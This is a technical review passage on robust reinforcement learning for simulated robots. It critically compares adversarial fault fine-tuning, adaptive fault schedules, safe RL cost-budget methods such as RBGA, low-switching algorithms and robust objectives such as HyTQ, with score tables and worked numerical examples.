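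Computing the faults in advance avoids training an adversary alongside the agent, but searching for them also uses the simulator. With the 2024 settings, the search would take at least 2.7 million steps on HalfCheetah, more than the fine-tuning. Ayabe and colleagues count only the fine-tuning steps when they describe the method as sample-efficient.

### Clean, random and adversarial practice

The table gives scores under attack on the D4RL scale, with undisturbed scores in brackets. The fully online agents were trained from scratch under adversarial faults.

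| Robot | Offline only | Fully online | Fine-tuned, no faults | Fine-tuned, random faults | Fine-tuned, adversarial faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 13.7 (111.1) | 57.0 (80.9) | 16.7 (88.5) | 57.4 (102.5) | 83.5 (84.3) |
| HalfCheetah | 12.1 (96.6) | 27.6 (34.2) | 41.0 (92.7) | 51.7 (93.7) | 55.3 (89.7) |
| Ant | −21.0 (119.9) | 24.0 (34.4) | 32.9 (127.7) | 56.2 (134.2) | 91.6 (130.0) |

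Interaction without faults produced 4 percent of the full gain on the Hopper, 67 percent on the HalfCheetah and 48 percent on the Ant, so interaction alone can help a lot or hardly at all. Random faults raised the share on every robot, to 63, 92 and 69 percent, so most of the benefit did not require finding the worst fault.

When the test faults were random, further training with random faults worked best on all three robots. Adversarial training did not help HalfCheetah in these tests, scoring 73.8 compared with 75.0 for the offline policy, so engineers who expect ordinary wear would have little reason to use it on that robot.

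The scores under attack are not worst-case scores for the fine-tuned policies, because Ayabe and colleagues ran a new search for the test faults against the policy as it was before fine-tuning. Only the offline policy was therefore tested on the faults found to harm it most. Even part of HalfCheetah's gain from clean interaction could come from this difference, since any change to a policy can make an old attack less effective. Running a new search against each fine-tuned policy would show whether it does.

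Ayabe and colleagues also tried keeping the behaviour-cloning term during adversarial fine-tuning. This slowed learning but lowered the final scores only slightly, which suggests that missing outcomes were a bigger obstacle than the pull towards recorded actions that is central to their Lemma 1. The experiment is not a clean test of the lemma, however, because during fine-tuning the term pulls the policy towards whatever actions are in the agent's memory, and these increasingly come from the agent itself. On the Hopper, the memory contained no expert data.

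The method also worked with IQL for the offline phase, followed by three million steps of SAC under faults. Scores under attack rose from 15.8 to 66.9 on Hopper, from 4.9 to 65.9 on HalfCheetah and from −24.0 to 113.9 on Ant, but Hopper's undisturbed score fell from 107.6 to 73.6.

### A weak online baseline

Under attack, the fully online agents score far below the adversarially fine-tuned ones, but on HalfCheetah and the Ant they also score only about 34 with healthy motors. They keep 81 percent of that score under attack on HalfCheetah and 70 percent on the Ant, while the fine-tuned agents keep 62 and 70 percent of theirs. On these two robots, the fine-tuned agents are ahead because they move much faster with healthy motors, not because they lose a smaller share of their performance. They keep a larger share only on the Hopper (99 percent against 70).

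This baseline is low. In the 2024 tests, ordinary online agents that had never trained with faults did better under attack than the agents that trained with faults from the start. On the D4RL scale, the ordinary agents' average returns correspond to about 60 on HalfCheetah and 142 on the Ant without a fault, and to 36 and 42 under attack. Either the agents that trained with faults had too little training, or the faults kept them from learning to walk properly.

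Ayabe and colleagues do not state how many steps the fully online agents trained for. If it was a million, the fine-tuned agents had the same amount of interaction, plus the expert recordings and 5 million steps of offline training. That comparison is fair for someone who already has good recordings and can collect only a little new interaction, but it cannot show that starting offline leads to a more robust policy in the end. Testing that would require agents that first learned online to run with healthy motors and then went through the same adversarial phase.

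### Changing the fault probability during training

Ayabe and colleagues also varied q over three million steps. Their linear schedule raises it by the same amount at each update. The adaptive schedule changes it according to the agent's progress:

change in q = η · (R̄ₙ − R̄ₙ₋₁), where R̄ₙ = βRₙ + (1 − β)R̄ₙ₋₁

Rₙ is the latest test score under faults, R̄ₙ is a smoothed version of it, and η controls how much q changes. On a scale where 1 matches an expert, suppose the smoothed score was 0.60 and the agent now scores 0.70. With β = 0.9 the new smoothed score is 0.69, and with η = 1 the algorithm raises q by 0.09. The algorithm lowers q if the score falls.

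As long as q stays between 0 and 1, it equals its starting value plus η times the agent's total improvement so far. The schedule therefore ties q to the agent's current performance, not to how long it has trained. Each evaluation uses the current q, so raising q too fast lowers the next score and slows the schedule.

A lemma in the paper shows that if the return changes by at most L for each unit of q, and the last round of training improved the return by ΔJ, then q can rise by up to ΔJ/L without an expected loss. For example, with L = 80 points and an improvement of 4 points, q can rise by 0.05. However, the adaptive rule does not estimate L. The lemma also covers only the return at the current mixture of healthy and faulty motors, so the undisturbed return could still fall.

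| Robot | Fixed q, 1 million steps | Linear, 1 million | Adaptive, 1 million | Linear, 3 million | Adaptive, 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 83.5 (84.3) | 30.7 (95.1) | 87.9 (100.2) | 79.1 (76.5) | 81.5 (97.5) |
| HalfCheetah | 55.3 (89.7) | 58.7 (91.7) | 63.4 (89.0) | 76.4 (88.7) | 75.1 (93.0) |
| Ant | 91.6 (130.0) | 84.6 (125.0) | 98.2 (124.8) | 117.7 (123.7) | 118.5 (130.8) |

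After three million steps the two schedules are about equal under attack, and the adaptive one has the higher undisturbed score on every robot. On the Hopper, this advantage depends on when training stops, since after two million steps the adaptive agent scored 75.0 undisturbed and the linear one 86.8. Ayabe and colleagues chose β and η by the average score in the same three test conditions, which favours the adaptive schedule. They did not run a fixed q for three million steps, so part of the later improvement on HalfCheetah and the Ant may come from longer training.

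### Constant and changing faults

In all these tests, a fault stays the same throughout an episode. Ayabe and colleagues also fine-tuned agents against an attack that uses the critic's gradients to choose a new fault at every step, within the same limits. The table shows the scores after three million steps.

| Robot | Fault in the test | Offline only | Practised with constant faults | Practised with changing faults |
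|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Constant | 13.7 | 81.5 | 69.6 |
| Hopper | Changing | 11.8 | 73.0 | 85.1 |
| HalfCheetah | Constant | 12.1 | 75.1 | 64.2 |
| HalfCheetah | Changing | 35.2 | 51.1 | 61.7 |
| Ant | Constant | −21.0 | 118.5 | 103.1 |
| Ant | Changing | 72.1 | 49.6 | 97.1 |

Fine-tuning worked best against the kind of fault it used. On the Ant, fine-tuning with constant faults made the agent perform worse against changing faults than before. Fine-tuning with changing faults transferred better to constant faults, but on HalfCheetah it lowered the score without faults from 96.6 to 70.1.

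The changing attack is also much weaker than it could be. An adversary that can pick a new fault at every step can also keep the same one, so its worst case must be at least as bad as the worst constant fault. Yet the offline Ant scored 72.1 against the changing attack and −21.0 against the constant one. The gradient attack evidently missed very damaging faults, so the scores in the "changing" rows are a poor estimate of the true worst case.

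### Where the practice takes place

All of this fine-tuning took place in the simulator that had produced the recordings. A developer with a simulator that accurate could skip the offline phase and train against faults from the start, which would avoid the difficulty of offline robustness, although using recordings can still save training time.

Without such a simulator, the faults have to occur on real equipment. A million steps is at least 1,000 full episodes, and at q = 0.5 about half of the Hopper's episodes would include a fault chosen to make it fall. Software can create the fault without damaging any motors by multiplying each command by 0.7 before sending it, but the robot would still physically fall. The equivalent in the vasopressin example would be deliberately withholding the drug from some patients for whom the rule had ordered it, so that the algorithm could learn to compensate.

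As a compromise, the agent can practise with faults in an approximate simulator before running on the real robot, but it may learn corrections that suit the simulator's errors. A short period of cautious exploration on the real robot could fix this.

### Limiting the cost of exploration

Safe reinforcement learning gives each step a cost, such as a penalty for bending a joint too far, as well as a reward. The agent maximises its return while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. A common method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and raises λ whenever the total cost exceeds the limit.

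A safe policy learned offline can be a poor starting point for further training online. In *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) continued training such a policy on a simulated task with a cost limit of 20. Its cost stayed far below the limit, and it earned less reward than an agent trained from scratch. Offline training had given unfamiliar actions high estimated costs, while most recorded actions had a cost of zero, so the agent kept to the recorded ones. The right value of λ, the weight on cost relative to reward, was also unknown for the offline policy.

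Before any interaction, Chen and colleagues' method, Marvel, re-estimates the offline policy's rewards and costs from the same dataset but drops the penalties on unfamiliar actions. It then adjusts λ quickly in response to cost violations. In the experiments, the new estimates for unfamiliar actions tended to be too optimistic. Chen and colleagues consider this useful at the start of online learning because it encourages exploration. However, the same optimism could make a robot with a weak motor fall, and Marvel doesn't introduce any faults during training.

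Other methods keep the offline policy as a guide. *FOSP* (2024) freezes it, trains a new policy partly on rollouts in a learned model, and switches between the two while collecting data. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RBGA*, also take into account how much cost the robot has already incurred in the current episode. The remaining budget at step t is

bₜ = d − (cost so far)

where d is the limit for the episode. At each step, the guide and the new policy both propose an action, and a critic estimates the cost of the rest of the episode after each. The algorithm takes the guide's action if its estimate fits the budget and exceeds the new policy's estimate by no more than a margin ζ. Otherwise it takes the new policy's action if that fits. If neither fits, it takes the cheaper one.

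In the experiments, d is 30 and ζ is 1. Suppose the robot has used 22 of the 30, and the estimates are 6 for the guide's action and 5.5 for the new policy's. The guide's action fits the remaining 8 and is within the margin, so the robot executes it. If the robot had used 25, neither action would fit the remaining 5, and it would execute the new policy's action. The guide takes part in fewer steps of each episode as training proceeds, and in none after 40 percent of training.

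Yu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the expected cost of this combination can exceed d. The excess is at most that of the new policy alone, plus a term that depends on ζ and on the critic's largest error, ε. With no discounting and a guide that can act in all 75 steps of an episode, this term comes to

37.5 · (ζ + 2ε)

Even with a perfect critic, the bound is 37.5, which exceeds the limit of 30. The bound shows which errors matter but gives no useful assurance at these settings. It also covers only the average over episodes, so a single episode can be much worse.

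On four simulated tasks in which two robot hands pass or throw an object, RBGA kept its cost close to the limit and achieved higher rewards and success rates than six other methods. Without the budget rule, it took longer to bring the cost under the limit. The settings imply that training took about 41 million steps of interaction, spread over 512 simulated environments running in parallel. The physical robot only ran a finished policy for grasping a cube, so the experiment does not show that RBGA can learn safely on real hardware. None of the training included adversarial disturbances. A fault that begins halfway through an episode could make the critic underestimate the cost just when the budget rule depends on that estimate.

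### Limiting the number of policy changes

In some fields, the main obstacle is changing the policy, because each new version needs testing and approval. Yin and colleagues review methods that learn online with few policy changes. Some limit how often the policy switches, while others collect data in a few batches and examine the results only between batches.

The APEVE algorithm is designed for problems with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. It keeps a set of candidate policies and, in each stage, runs those that visit particular states and actions most often. It then uses the new data to estimate every candidate's return and eliminates those clearly worse than the best. Over T episodes, it needs on the order of H log log T batches and HSA log log T policy switches. With H = 10, S = 20, A = 4 and a million episodes, this is about 26 batches and 2,100 switches, ignoring constants,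 whereas an ordinary online learner could change its policy a million times. Any algorithm whose average loss per episode shrinks towards zero needs at least the order of HSA switches, which is 800 here.

These results concern return without disturbances, and changing the policy fewer times does not make the exploration itself safer. Adversarial training could still be done in batches. An engineer could choose a set of faults, have one policy approved, run it with those faults and retrain offline on the results. Ayabe and colleagues' method updates the policy after every step, but its faults are fixed in advance, so a version with a few batches seems feasible. After each retraining, however, the faults would target an outdated policy, and searching for new ones would again require interaction.

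### Robust objectives without disturbed practice

Another approach combines recordings with undisturbed interaction and leaves the disturbance to the calculation. Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar (2024), in *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data*, replace the fixed limit on the adversary with a price. The worst-case value of the next state becomes

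min over P of { average of V(s') under P + λ · D(P, P₀) }

Here λ is the penalty per unit of the distance D from the nominal environment P₀, so a small λ means a strong adversary. If D is the total variation distance, the worst-case value is the ordinary average after capping every value at λ above the lowest possible value. For the earlier action with a 0.9 chance of reaching the state worth 10, the worst-case value is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 when λ = 4, and equals the ordinary average of 9 when λ is 10 or more.

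Their algorithm, HyTQ, learns these values from a dataset and from new runs in the nominal environment. The dataset needs to cover only what the best robust policy would do in that environment. The purely offline algorithm in the same paper needs data that cover what any policy might do, including in the disturbed environments. Interaction therefore reduces how much the dataset must cover, even without disturbing the robot. Theory for robust learning through interaction is still fairly new. *ORVIT* (2025), which studies it for two other distances, notes that earlier work mainly assumed either a fixed dataset or a simulator that produces samples on request.

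The adversary in HyTQ, as with the Kullback–Leibler sets, can make recorded kinds of outcomes more likely but cannot introduce new ones, so the objective does not account for support shift. The method can prepare a robot for a floor where it slips more often than in training, but not for a push into a posture that its own actions never produce.
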